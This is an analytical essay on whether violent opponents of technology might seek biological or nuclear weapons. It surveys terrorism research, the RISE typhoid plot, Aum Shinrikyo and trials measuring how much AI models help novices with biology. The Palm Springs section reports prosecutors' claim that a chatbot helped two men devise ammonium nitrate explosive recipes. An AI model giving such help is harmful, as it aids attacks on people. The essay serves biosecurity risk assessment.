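A violent opponent of technology might be trying to stop one technology, bring down industrial society, kill most people, or end humanity. People often confuse these aims, but they call for different weapons.

| Aim | Conventional weapons | A biological weapon | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one technology | Arson, sabotage and murder can at least delay it | Poor fit, because a disease can't single out the people who build the technology | One bomb could destroy a site, along with the city around it |
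| Bring down industrial society | Sabotage of power and communications, on a scale nobody has managed | Uncertain, because a disease kills people and leaves machines intact | A large nuclear war might do it |
| Kill most people | Far too weak | A very deadly contagious disease might do it | Only a very large war could |
| End humanity | Far too weak | Perhaps an engineered pathogen | Perhaps a large war, through its effects on climate and harvests |

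Someone who only wants to stop AI would gain very little from a plague, because it would kill nurses and farmers along with chip designers and leave the chip factories standing.

Industrial society needs people to run its power stations and drive its lorries, so a plague might seem better suited to bringing it down, but the disease would probably have to be far deadlier than Covid-19. A plague that fell short might strengthen industrial society. Covid-19 killed millions of people and left rich countries more dependent on technology than before. Office workers moved their meetings online, and companies made vaccines with new genetic methods.

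Nuclear weapons destroy machines as well as people, but a group would need a lot of them. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) judge that terrorists could not plausibly get enough bombs to destroy humanity and would have to provoke states into using theirs. They regard disease as the only existing weapon with which a small group might conceivably destroy humanity alone, because germs copy themselves and spread from person to person.

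### Three motives for destroying humanity

Terrorists usually want something from the survivors of an attack, so it is not obvious why any of them would want to kill everyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman think that among eight billion people, at least a handful of individuals will almost certainly want to end the world, out of despair, trauma or delusion. If the rate were one in a hundred million (an invented figure), there would be 80 such people.

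They find some reassurance in the difficulty of the task, which would be much harder for one person than for a group. The members of a group need a reason they can share. People design ideologies to be passed on, so an ideology can provide that reason more easily than a private delusion can. Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three ideologies that seem capable of providing it.

*Cathartic utopianism* is the belief that the present world is corrupt and must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it. Some adherents expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild, and others expect only souls to survive. Most wait for God or some other outside force to destroy the world. The dangerous ones think they have to start the destruction themselves, as the leader of Aum Shinrikyo did. Kallenborn and Ackerman also list Heaven's Gate, an American group that believed in salvation by extraterrestrials,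 but its members killed themselves and attacked nobody else.

*Extreme environmentalism*, in their sense, is the belief that humanity or its civilisation must end so that other species can flourish. They quote Pentti Linkola, a Finnish writer who said he would willingly press a button that killed him if millions of other people would die too. They also count Kaczynski as an extreme environmentalist, but note that he would have been satisfied with the end of civilisation.

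*Strong negative utilitarianism* is the moral theory that only reducing suffering matters, so happiness can't make up for pain. A world without people contains no human pain, so by this theory it is better than any world in which someone feels even slight pain. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that a believer in this theory ought to become a "benevolent world-exploder". Smart meant this as an objection, and most philosophers have treated it as one. In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted the idea.

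Of the three, only extreme environmentalism has much to do with technology, and even there technology matters mainly as the means by which people damage nature. Supporters of the three views would also make poor allies because their goals conflict. An eco-extremist wants to leave the Earth to wild animals, but a strict negative utilitarian who counted animal suffering would want the animals dead too, and a cathartic utopian may need a habitable planet for the survivors.

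### Three pathways

Kallenborn and Ackerman then describe three pathways by which such people could cause "existential harm". They use the term for both human extinction and a worldwide collapse of civilisation, so it includes what Kaczynski wanted.

First, terrorists might *attack* by releasing an engineered pathogen, tricking nuclear powers into a war, or one day misusing a superintelligent AI. All of these would take extraordinary skill, and starting a war would also depend on how the states' leaders reacted.

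The second is *sabotage of protective measures*, which Kallenborn and Ackerman call "existential spoilers". *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, a shorter version of their study published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, describes a hypothetical sect leader who drives a truck bomb onto a launch pad and delays a rocket that was about to deflect an asteroid. The attack requires little more than fertiliser and a truck, but it would work only if an asteroid were already approaching and no second rocket were available.

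Hostility to technology matters most on this pathway, because the technology someone hates may be the protective measure. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine radical environmentalists who wish no one dead but sabotage a project to cool the climate artificially because they fear it will harm nature. The Nigerian politicians who halted polio vaccination in 2003 caused harm in a similar way, though on a smaller scale and without violence. Someone who burned down an AI laboratory might likewise destroy the work of the people trying to make its systems safe.

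The third pathway is *systemic harm*, in which the damage comes from how societies react to an attack with smaller aims. A government might respond to a germ attack by restricting synthetic biology so severely that scientists lack the tools to fight the next natural pandemic. It might focus its money and attention on counter-terrorism and neglect other dangers, or remove the safeguards from a powerful AI to hunt the attackers. Violence against technology could easily provoke such overreactions, but they would lead to extinction only if a separate catastrophe happened at the wrong moment.

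Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm is "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term. They call this judgement preliminary and don't attach a number to it. They can't test it against past successes, because nobody would survive a success to study it. Their judgement also doesn't cover an attack that killed a million people without destroying civilisation, which would still be among the worst atrocities in history.

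Their judgement depends mostly on how hard the attacks would be, and they warn that technologies such as AI could make such attacks considerably easier. AI models are far more capable now than in 2023, so this part of their analysis is probably more out of date than their account of motives.

### RISE

At least one group has wanted to kill most of humanity and started preparing to do it. In November 1971 two Chicago college students, 19-year-old Allen Schwander (some sources spell it Schwandner) and 18-year-old Steven Pera, apparently founded an organisation called RISE. A police informant said the R, S and E stood for reconstruction, society and extermination, but had forgotten what the I stood for.

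*The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E* (Koerner, 2013) quotes a case study that summarises Schwander's six-page manifesto. Schwander wrote that people were destroying themselves and the planet, and that the environment could be saved only by killing everyone except a small group who would live in harmony with nature. He planned to recruit eight couples to repopulate the Earth.

Tucker (1999) reports in *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* that the students collected eight kinds of microbe, including those that cause typhoid, diphtheria, dysentery and meningitis. They talked of spraying germs from aircraft and contaminating city water. They first meant to attack the whole world but later narrowed their target to the five states around Chicago. Even if they had killed everyone in those states, roughly 99 percent of humanity would have survived, along with nearly all the industry that Schwander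 blamed for ruining nature.

Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, gives the fullest account of how the plot ended. Pera had dropped all his courses except biology, which gave him access to a college laboratory. He also volunteered at a hospital laboratory until officials there discovered that he was growing unauthorised cultures, destroyed them and made him leave. The founders were giving their recruits three injections against typhoid. On 16 January 1972, after the second injection, two recruits went to the police, who arrested Schwander and Pera two days later.

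Police believed that the pair were a few days away from contaminating Chicago's water. The city's water commissioner told reporters there had been "no overt act" and no danger to the supply, according to Press' *Poison plot alleged* (1972). The commissioner had an obvious reason to keep the public calm, but the police also had a reason to make their arrests look timely. Later tests apparently confirmed that the students had typhoid bacteria. Investigators had first feared that they had botulinum toxin, but they did not.

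Pera and Schwander skipped bail and fled to Cuba. Pera returned in 1974, made a plea agreement and received five years' probation, a light sentence for someone accused of plotting to kill millions. The Cubans imprisoned Schwander. *Chicagoan Killed in Cuba Jail?* (Petaque and Braden, 1978) relayed a report from hijackers expelled from Cuba that he had been beaten to death in prison in 1974.

Illinois prosecutors described RISE as a white racist group that wanted to breed a "master race". Schwander's manifesto is better evidence of his motive than a prosecutor's statement after the arrest, and Tucker also attributes the plot to ecological ideas, mixed with the drug culture of the time. If that is right, RISE is a real instance of G3. It is a weaker instance of someone moving from hatred of technology to mass murder, because the students objected to what people did to nature and seem to have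 had no qualms about laboratories, vaccines or aircraft.

The way the plot failed supports Kallenborn and Ackerman's point about groups. Suppose each recruit has a 20 percent chance of going to the police, independently of the others (an invented figure). The chance that none of *n* recruits does so is

P(no informer) = 0.8ⁿ.

That is about 26 percent for six recruits and 4 percent for the 14 the founders needed to make up eight couples. A tool that let one person do the work of several would remove the risk of informers as well as the need for helpers. It would also make people with private delusions dangerous in a way that they mostly are not today.

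### Calls for a virus that kills only people

Much of the writing that researchers cite as evidence for this motive comes from people who, as far as anyone knows, never tried to act on it. A notorious example is "Eco-Kamikazes Wanted", a 1989 item in the journal of Earth First!, an American radical environmental movement. Writing under the name Gula, its author asked for research on a virus that would eliminate human beings, and insisted that it spare every other species because otherwise it would be "just another technological fix".

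The idea had been around in the movement for some time. According to an archive kept by the IWW, a radical labour union, a columnist calling himself "Miss Ann Thropy" had welcomed AIDS in the same journal in 1987 because it killed people and not animals. Other radicals were appalled, and *Fifth Estate*'s *Cheerleaders for the Plague* (1989) attacked both the columnist and another writer who had made a supposedly scientific case for the epidemic. *Fifth Estate*'s editors are a good example of people who were deeply hostile to industrial technology but disgusted by the idea of mass death.

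Rumours made the movement sound more capable than it was. In 1991 a San Francisco newspaper printed a former CIA agent's claim that Earth First! had secret cells of scientists developing a virus to wipe out humanity. Judi Bari, an Earth First! organiser, replied in *"Tabloid attack" on Earth First* (1991) that the agent had offered no details or proof, and that the reporter's best evidence was an anonymous letter in a 1984 issue of the movement's journal. Bari was defending her own movement, but no such cells have come to light since.

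The Gaia Liberation Front went further in its manifesto, which Kallenborn and Ackerman quote, calling humanity an "alien species" and a "cancer" that must be removed from the planet. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Church of Euthanasia Timeline* describes the group as "amorphous" and notes that it proposed using genetically engineered viruses to do this. There is no public record of the group having a laboratory or carrying out an attack.

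The manifesto may not be wholly serious. Its subtitle, "A Modest Proposal", comes from Jonathan Swift's satire, which suggested eating babies. It appears on the website of the Church of Euthanasia, which is known for absurd protests in the style of the Dadaists. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which dates from 1991, also hopes for a planet without people, but it only asks people to stop having children. Someone can therefore want humanity to end without being willing to kill anyone.

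These texts can still be dangerous. Schwander, too, had only a six-page manifesto until his friend started growing typhoid. But an investigator reading it could not have told him apart from a crank or a satirist. The useful evidence was the cultures in the hospital laboratory, which the hospital destroyed, apparently without anyone realising what they were for.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On Saturday 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, blew up his car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that was closed that day. The explosion killed him and injured four other people, according to *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died* (Hernandez, 2025). *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that the blast gutted the building but damaged no embryos,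 and describes the site as possibly the largest bomb scene ever in Southern California.

Bartkus's motive was opposition to human life itself. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* attributes the attack to anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence, and to pro-mortalism, the view that not existing is best. In a recording he left behind, Bartkus said he was angry that he existed and that nobody had obtained his consent. Journalists linked him to efilism, a fringe philosophy that regards life as a mistake because of the suffering it contains. This is close to negative utilitarianism, a motive that Kallenborn and Ackerman had not found in any violent group two years earlier.

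He was not opposing technology. The clinic practised in vitro fertilisation, but Bartkus objected to babies however their parents conceived them.

Prosecutors alleged that Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington State who had met Bartkus in online forums and shared his views, sent him about 180 pounds of ammonium nitrate and paid for another 90. Park stayed with Bartkus for two weeks in early 2025, and the two allegedly ran experiments in a garage. Park died in custody that June, apparently by suicide, before any court tested the allegations.

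According to the Justice Department, records from an AI chat application showed that Bartkus had researched explosives made with ammonium nitrate three days before Park arrived. A newspaper report reproduced by the AI Incident Database describes a larger role for the chatbot. According to that report, prosecutors said that both men consulted it and that it helped them devise recipes during more than a year of planning.

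The case shows that a person with this motive will turn to a chatbot for technical help, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot made him more capable of an attack. Terrorists built ammonium nitrate bombs long before chatbots existed, including the one that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. Investigators also reported finding a similar recipe at Park's home. The chatbot may have saved Bartkus some time, corrected a dangerous mistake or told him nothing he couldn't have found elsewhere.

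Bartkus did not behave as if he wanted mass death either. He believed that nobody should exist, yet he bombed a building at the weekend, when it was closed, although he could have attacked a crowd. He wrote that suicide was his main reason. People who believe that life is bad for everyone may still act for much more personal reasons.

### From hating technology to using a plague or a bomb

So far, there has been little overlap between people who wanted mass death and people who opposed technology. Someone could still be both, but there are several objections to the idea that hatred of technology would lead someone to choose an engineered disease or a nuclear weapon.

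One reason an eco-extremist might reject these weapons is that they could harm nature. This counts more heavily against nuclear war than against disease, since fire, fallout and a darkened sky would kill forests and animals too. A disease that infected only people would suit an eco-extremist better than any bomb, which was why "Miss Ann Thropy" admired AIDS and Gula demanded a virus specific to humans. But many dangerous germs, such as those that cause plague and anthrax, also infect animals. Wildlife would also suffer if people died so quickly that chemical works and nuclear reactors were left unattended, though an eco-extremist might reply that animals have flourished around Chernobyl since the people left.

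Mass death would also kill people on the attackers' own side, such as the families of workers who resent automation or the compatriots of nationalists. This is a problem even for someone who wants humanity to go back to hunting and gathering. Rich countries have most of the hospitals and vaccine factories, so an epidemic could easily do the most damage among remote peoples who live with the least technology, as European diseases did in the Americas. RISE tried to protect its members with injections, but that can work only if the group is tiny and regards everyone else as expendable. None of this would deter a misanthrope who wants to die too.

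The hypocrisy of using technology to attack technology is a weaker deterrent than it seems. An opponent of biotechnology who engineers a virus relies on what he condemns, and Gula was evidently uneasy about that, but people often tolerate such inconsistency. The Taliban denounced the internet and kept using messaging apps, and Kaczynski thought revolutionaries could use modern technology to attack the technological system. Lack of skill is a more serious obstacle. A person who hates laboratories is unlikely to spend the years in them needed to become good at the work, so people with this motive may be less skilled than average.

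People who oppose AI because they expect it to kill everyone have even less reason to want a plague, since they are trying to keep humanity alive. Their fear could lead them to seek mass death only if they decided that losing most people would be better than losing everyone. For that plan to work, the disease would have to kill enough people to end AI research in every country without killing everyone, and the survivors would have to choose not to resume the research. Nobody can control an epidemic that precisely, and the knowledge of how to build AI would survive in books and on hard drives.

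Together these objections suggest that very few opponents of technology would ever choose such a weapon, though they don't rule it out. The historical record is also less reassuring than it seems about people who want to end all suffering by ending humanity. Such a person would have no use for a small attack, which would cause pain without bringing the goal any closer. They might do nothing visible for years, and so wouldn't appear in a list of past attacks. Schwander and Bartkus both settled for something much smaller than their beliefs called for, but two cases are too few to establish that everyone else would do the same.

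*Avatars of the Earth* (Kallenborn and Bleek, 2020) is the most direct assessment of whether radical environmentalists might use CBRN weapons. It finds that most of them embrace non-violence, and that those who do turn violent mostly do so in limited ways. It also finds a fringe that is motivated to commit large-scale violence, including with CBRN weapons, and is held back mostly by a lack of capability. Kallenborn and Bleek regard members of this fringe as "plausible perpetrators" of a serious CBRN attack, should one occur.

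Kallenborn and Bleek stress that terrorists with both the motive and the means for a mass-casualty attack are outliers, and note that experts disagree sharply about how likely one is. But they add that radical environmentalism attracts some unusually capable people, so opponents of technology are not necessarily bad at using it. Someone can study biology out of love for living things and later come to see people as the threat to them.

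Their finding about what holds the fringe back matters more for G4 than the fringe's size. If these people are held back mainly by not knowing how to carry out an attack, then anything that teaches them or does the work for them, including an AI model, could turn some of them into attackers without changing their beliefs. Easier laboratory work would make little difference if they refrained because they thought mass murder was wrong.

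## Whether such a group could make a biological weapon

If lack of capability is the main restraint on the violent fringe, the danger depends on G4, the premise that some people who want mass death can obtain the means to cause it. As far as anyone knows, no opponent of technology has ever made a working biological weapon. Hardly anyone else outside a government has made one either, and those who failed include a wealthy sect with its own scientists. They failed partly because they lacked knowledge, which AI models can increasingly provide, but it is much less clear how much a chatbot's advice helps someone in a laboratory.

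### The record of bioterrorism

In a 2022 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Gary Ackerman, Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek reported that only 38 of the more than 200,000 terrorist events in the Global Terrorism Database from 1970 to 2019, about 0.02 percent, involved biological weapons. They also cite POICN, a database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, which listed 107 bioterrorist incidents at its last update in 2017.

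POICN's number is higher because POICN also includes plots and attempts to acquire a germ or toxin, whereas the Global Terrorism Database covers only attacks and attempted attacks. RISE, whose founders grew bacteria but never released any, fits POICN's definition but probably not the Global Terrorism Database's.

Neither figure is a count of attempts to cause a plague. Researchers could identify the germ or toxin in 86 of the POICN incidents. In 53 of these it was a toxin, which can't spread from person to person, and in 36 of the 53 it was ricin, a poison better suited to killing individuals than large numbers of people. The attackers often had modest aims. In 1984, for example, a sect in Oregon made about 750 people ill, killing nobody, to try to keep them from voting in a local election. Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek found no evidence of a successful mass-casualty attack with a contagious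 disease.

This record puts only a loose limit on the risk. If no such attack has happened in 50 years, the rule of thumb applied earlier to attacks on technology gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 50, or 6 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack within a decade would be 46 percent. The true rate is surely much lower, but the reasons for thinking so depend on what past attackers lacked, and future attackers may have it.

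Another article from the Combating Terrorism Center objects to relying on past incidents because the technology for altering living things is now easier to get. States and scientific elites once controlled most of it, but companies now sell much of it, and amateurs can buy simple gene-editing kits. But the article says amateurs lack the practical knowledge to pose a serious threat, and that the main new dangers are likely to come from trained insiders, irresponsible experimenters and groups that a state secretly supports.

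### Who wants these weapons and who could make them

Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek rate the intent and capability of possible attackers on a five-step scale from very low to very high. Intent depends mostly on motive, so they rate it separately for Islamist extremists, apocalyptic cults, ethno-nationalists, the far right, the far left, and a combined group of animal-rights and environmental extremists. They assess people with private grudges or delusions case by case. Such people account for about 17 percent of the POICN incidents.

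Capability depends more on organisation. The scale runs from lone actors through small cells and formal organisations to state-sponsored groups, with a separate category for a scientist with inside access. The classification also distinguishes crude weapons from sophisticated ones and contagious agents from non-contagious ones, because a group can want a weapon it cannot make.

Apocalyptic cults probably have the greatest interest in sophisticated biological weapons. Environmental extremists have a somewhat elevated interest in particular agents and delivery methods. Their rating is based more on theoretical analyses than on cases. The two papers cited for it are by Ackerman and by Kallenborn and Bleek, so it does not independently confirm those researchers' earlier view that this fringe is dangerous. All the ratings are preliminary.

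Opponents of technology have no category of their own. An anarchist who burns data centres would count as far left, a group with relatively little interest in biological weapons. Schwander would count as an environmentalist. Someone who attacks AI companies out of fear of extinction might have to count as an individual case. Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek cite Thomas Guarrieri and Collin Meisel's finding that extremists focused on a single issue were more likely to pursue chemical or biological weapons than those on the far left or far right. Hatred of AI could be such an issue, although a motive for seeking a poison is not necessarily a motive for seeking a contagious pathogen.

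The most capable attackers in this scheme have a state sponsor or inside access. An insider, perhaps a biologist who comes to hate the direction of the field, is more plausible, because no government has an obvious reason to arm people who want to bring down the industrial society it depends on. Lone actors also get further than might be expected. In 31 percent of POICN events in which a lone actor pursued a biological weapon, the person released an agent, compared with 19 percent for formal organisations. But lone actors mostly chose crude agents, so the figure doesn't measure how likely they would be to carry out a more ambitious attack.

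### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known case of a non-state group with both the wish to kill on a huge scale and the resources to try. Shoko Asahara, a yoga teacher, founded it in Japan in the 1980s. He combined Buddhist and Hindu ideas with Christian prophecies of Armageddon, and taught that his followers would survive a coming world war. He also taught that killing people could benefit the victims by preventing them from accumulating bad karma, which gave his followers a way to justify murder.

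In 1989 members murdered a lawyer who was helping families oppose the sect, along with his wife and baby son. The following year Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament, and all lost badly. The sect began working on biological weapons at about that time.

Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and claimed many more in Russia. Followers handed over their savings and paid for courses and rituals, and the sect ran businesses, including a chain of computer shops. Estimates of its wealth range from several hundred million dollars to more than a billion. Its legal status as a religious body made the police cautious about investigating it. It also attracted well-educated people, among them Seiichi Endo, who had done graduate work in virology, and Masami Tsuchiya, a trained organic chemist.

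Endo's group tried to produce botulinum toxin and released the product around Tokyo, with no known casualties. In 1993 members released anthrax bacteria from the sect's building in a Tokyo neighbourhood. Residents complained of a foul smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, and scientists later found that the strain was harmless. Members also travelled to Zaire, reportedly to look for the Ebola virus, but there is no evidence that they found it.

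The sect's chemists did better than its biologists. Tsuchiya made small amounts of the nerve agent sarin, and the sect built a plant to produce it by the tonne, but the plant never worked properly. In June 1994 members released sarin in Matsumoto, where judges were hearing a land dispute involving the sect. The attack killed eight people. On 20 March 1995, when a police raid seemed imminent, members released a hurriedly made, impure batch on five Tokyo subway trains. Fourteen people died and thousands sought treatment. The police raided the sect two days later, and Japan executed Asahara and 12 followers in 2018.

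Aum also wanted nuclear weapons. It bought a sheep station in Western Australia where members looked for uranium, and a senior member who often visited Russia wrote a question about the price of a warhead in his notebook. Aum never got a bomb or, as far as anyone has established, the material for one.

People usually conclude that if Aum couldn't make a biological weapon, a handful of eco-extremists certainly couldn't. This is a strong argument, because Aum had more money and more trained people than any known opponent of technology and worked on the problem for years. Its sarin attack also shows that a group that fails to make a biological weapon can still kill people with a chemical one.

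But one group's failures are a poor guide to what is possible. A better-informed group could have avoided at least one of Aum Shinrikyo's mistakes, the use of a harmless strain. Asahara's followers also had reason to hide bad results, because it was dangerous to disappoint him. And they were working more than 30 years ago, with the biology and computers of the time.

Aum's record doesn't show how well a group that rejects technology would do, because Aum embraced technology. Its members thought science would give them power, and a young chemist could join without giving up chemistry. A movement that wants laboratories destroyed would have a much harder time recruiting such people. But Aum was also large and conspicuous, and a few quiet people might avoid the attention it repeatedly drew.

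### Why the wish and the skill rarely meet

The most influential recent statement of the danger is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei takes up Joy's worry about small groups with great destructive power and suggests why it hasn't come true. A person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, discipline and a promising career, and so has a lot to lose. People who want to kill thousands of strangers tend to have none of these. Ability and motive may therefore be negatively correlated, and he fears that AI will break the correlation by giving a "disturbed loner" the abilities of a professional virologist.

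He acknowledges exceptions, naming Kaczynski, Aum and Bruce Ivins. Ivins was an American biodefence researcher who, the FBI concluded, sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before any trial. If the FBI was right, he is the closest recorded example of the rogue insider.

To see what this argument depends on, consider a hypothetical country of 100 million adults in which 100 people want to cause mass death and 10,000 have the skill to make a serious biological weapon.

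| Assumption | Expected number with both wish and skill |
|---|---|
| Wish and skill are unrelated | 0.01 |
| People with the wish are a tenth as likely as others to have the skill | 0.001 |
| Same as the row above, but AI triples their chance of having the skill | 0.003 |
| AI gives the skill to one in ten of those with the wish | 10 |

If a group has a tiny chance of success, tripling it still leaves a tiny chance. The danger becomes much greater only if AI can take a fairly ordinary person through the whole process. Amodei writes that models of mid-2025 were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas, which fits the third row of the table. He also thinks that models without safeguards are approaching the point where someone with a science or engineering degree, but no training in biology, could make a weapon from start to finish. That would put the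 world close to the last row.

He takes the objection about motive most seriously. A disease takes months of patient work to make, may infect the attacker, can't easily be aimed at particular victims, and doesn't offer the military fantasy that many killers enjoy. He still considers this weak protection, because terrorists with a cause can be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were, and it would take only one person with the right combination of traits.

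Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian are more sceptical in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. They describe terrorist groups as conservative, preferring cheap, proven methods, and note that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of attacks in the last decade. They expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent. They make an exception for cults and nihilists who want mass casualties and have no supporters to lose, and regard them as the bigger biological danger. So the two accounts disagree more about how many practical barriers AI can remove than about motives.

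### Trials of planning and problem-solving

Researchers can test that disagreement by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet. In 2024 the research organisation RAND did this with teams that planned a biological attack on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such trials, reports that 15 teams took part and the AI made no significant difference (p = 0.64). If the AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 64 of every 100 such trials. But a trial with 15 teams could easily miss a real effect, and the models tested are now far out of date.

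Results changed in 2025, when Anthropic reported that novices using its Claude Opus 4 model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it in a trial on planning and acquiring a biological weapon. For the smaller Sonnet 4, the figure was 1.70. Amodei's "doubling or tripling" fits these figures, but a higher score doesn't make a plan proportionally more likely to produce a weapon. The trial groups were also very small.

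*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* reports a much larger trial, in which 67 specialists judged the results of 527 teams without knowing which teams had used AI. Overall, the help from AI stayed below the level the researchers had set as worrying. It was slightly above that level for radiological weapons, and biological weapons caused the least concern.

Yet AI can help novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no biological experience eight sets of difficult problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts working without AI for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

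The multiple makes the gain seem large because the starting point was so low. Accuracy rose from roughly 5 to 17 percent, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. More worryingly, the models often did better alone than when novices used them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not getting as much help from the models as they could have, which implies that the help could grow as users become more skilled, even if the models don't improve.

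### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help carries over to physical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory. Half had the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biological questions switched off. Participants worked alone, using harmless material, on tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and, beforehand, in how to use a chatbot.

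Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The people with AI did better at growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, with 68.8 percent succeeding compared with 55.3 percent of those without it. They also tended to get further through the steps of the other core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

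AI may still help, because too few participants finished for the trial to reliably detect an effect. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group to finish. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36 percent of the time. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

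Making a weapon takes many steps, and small gains at each step might multiply. If AI made each of five independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, overall success would become 1.4⁵, or about 5.4, times as likely. The trial showed no sign of such compounding, since the estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.3. But it left out buying materials, equipping a laboratory and joining the tasks into one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do, so it can't show how AI would affect the whole effort.

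Many people attributed the result to a lack of *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to write down. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chatbot conversations and found another cause. One task began with a choice that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly, but 27 of them had not used a workable approach in their last attempt. Of the other 29, 12 succeeded at the bench. That is a success rate of 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent (12 of 56) that had looked like a lack of manual skill.

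So bad advice from the models, as well as poor manual skill, held people back. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the errors, which makes the 2025 result a poor guide to what a similar trial would find today. The 41 percent figure may overstate the novices' ability, though, because those who made the right choice were perhaps the more able ones.

Some of Rodriguez's colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, go further. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes routine manual skills, which people can learn in days or weeks, from the ability to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. It accepts that expert judgement is a real barrier but argues that the simplest routes to harm don't require it. The laboratory trial only partly supports this argument. Novices learned to grow cells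 more easily than the researchers had predicted, but 144 of the 153 failed to complete the core sequence, even though nobody was trying to stop them.

### What the developers' own tests add

The models in these trials are old by December 2026 standards. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Companies can release and replace several generations of models in that time, so most of the evidence on newer models comes from the companies that sell them.

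In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged that the model could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of a higher threshold, which was being able to replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic has commercial reasons to play down such a danger, so its admission about known weapons deserves some weight. But a novice who had meaningful help could still be a long way from success.

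Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results for the successor model, released in November. Thirteen of 16 participants in an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria said they couldn't have completed it within 16 hours without the model. But graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model misjudged which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below the higher threshold, but complains that nobody has explained what score would have put it above.

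The comparison a developer chooses can also hide a growing risk. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, some with the company's Beam model and others with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Beam gave less help, though the difference was not statistically significant. This result is relevant to whether releasing Beam increases the risk, but it doesn't show how much either model adds to an internet search. If every developer compares its model only with the last one released, each can report a negligible increase in risk while the total risk keeps rising.

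Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents could also carry out initial interactions with specialised biological programs, which could let people use the programs without the usual expertise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Accurate guidance removes one cause of failure in the 2025 trial, though a novice still has to follow it.

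More skill would raise the risk of an attack, but less than proportionally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift in wet lab skill with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is opinion, not measurement, but a smaller increase in risk than in skill makes sense because a more skilled novice must still want to kill, find materials and avoid the police.

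### Would people who reject technology use AI?

All this assumes that the attacker is willing to ask an AI for help. Someone who thinks AI is evil may refuse, but nobody appears to have studied this directly. A sincere refusal would deprive the people most hostile to AI of the tool most likely to make them dangerous.

Violent opponents of technology might not all refuse to use chatbots. Kaczynski's admirers, for instance, can follow his example and regard a chatbot as equipment captured from the enemy. Other violent people already use chatbots. Besides Bartkus, the Palm Springs bomber, CSIS mentions a man accused over a bombing in Delhi in November 2025, who according to Indian investigators used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about explosives. Neither man opposed technology, so these cases show only that attackers find chatbots convenient.

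Avoiding AI also takes effort. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search engines, as well as chatbots, to keep their internet-only group from using AI. An eco-extremist who looks up a scientific term may read an AI's answer without intending to.

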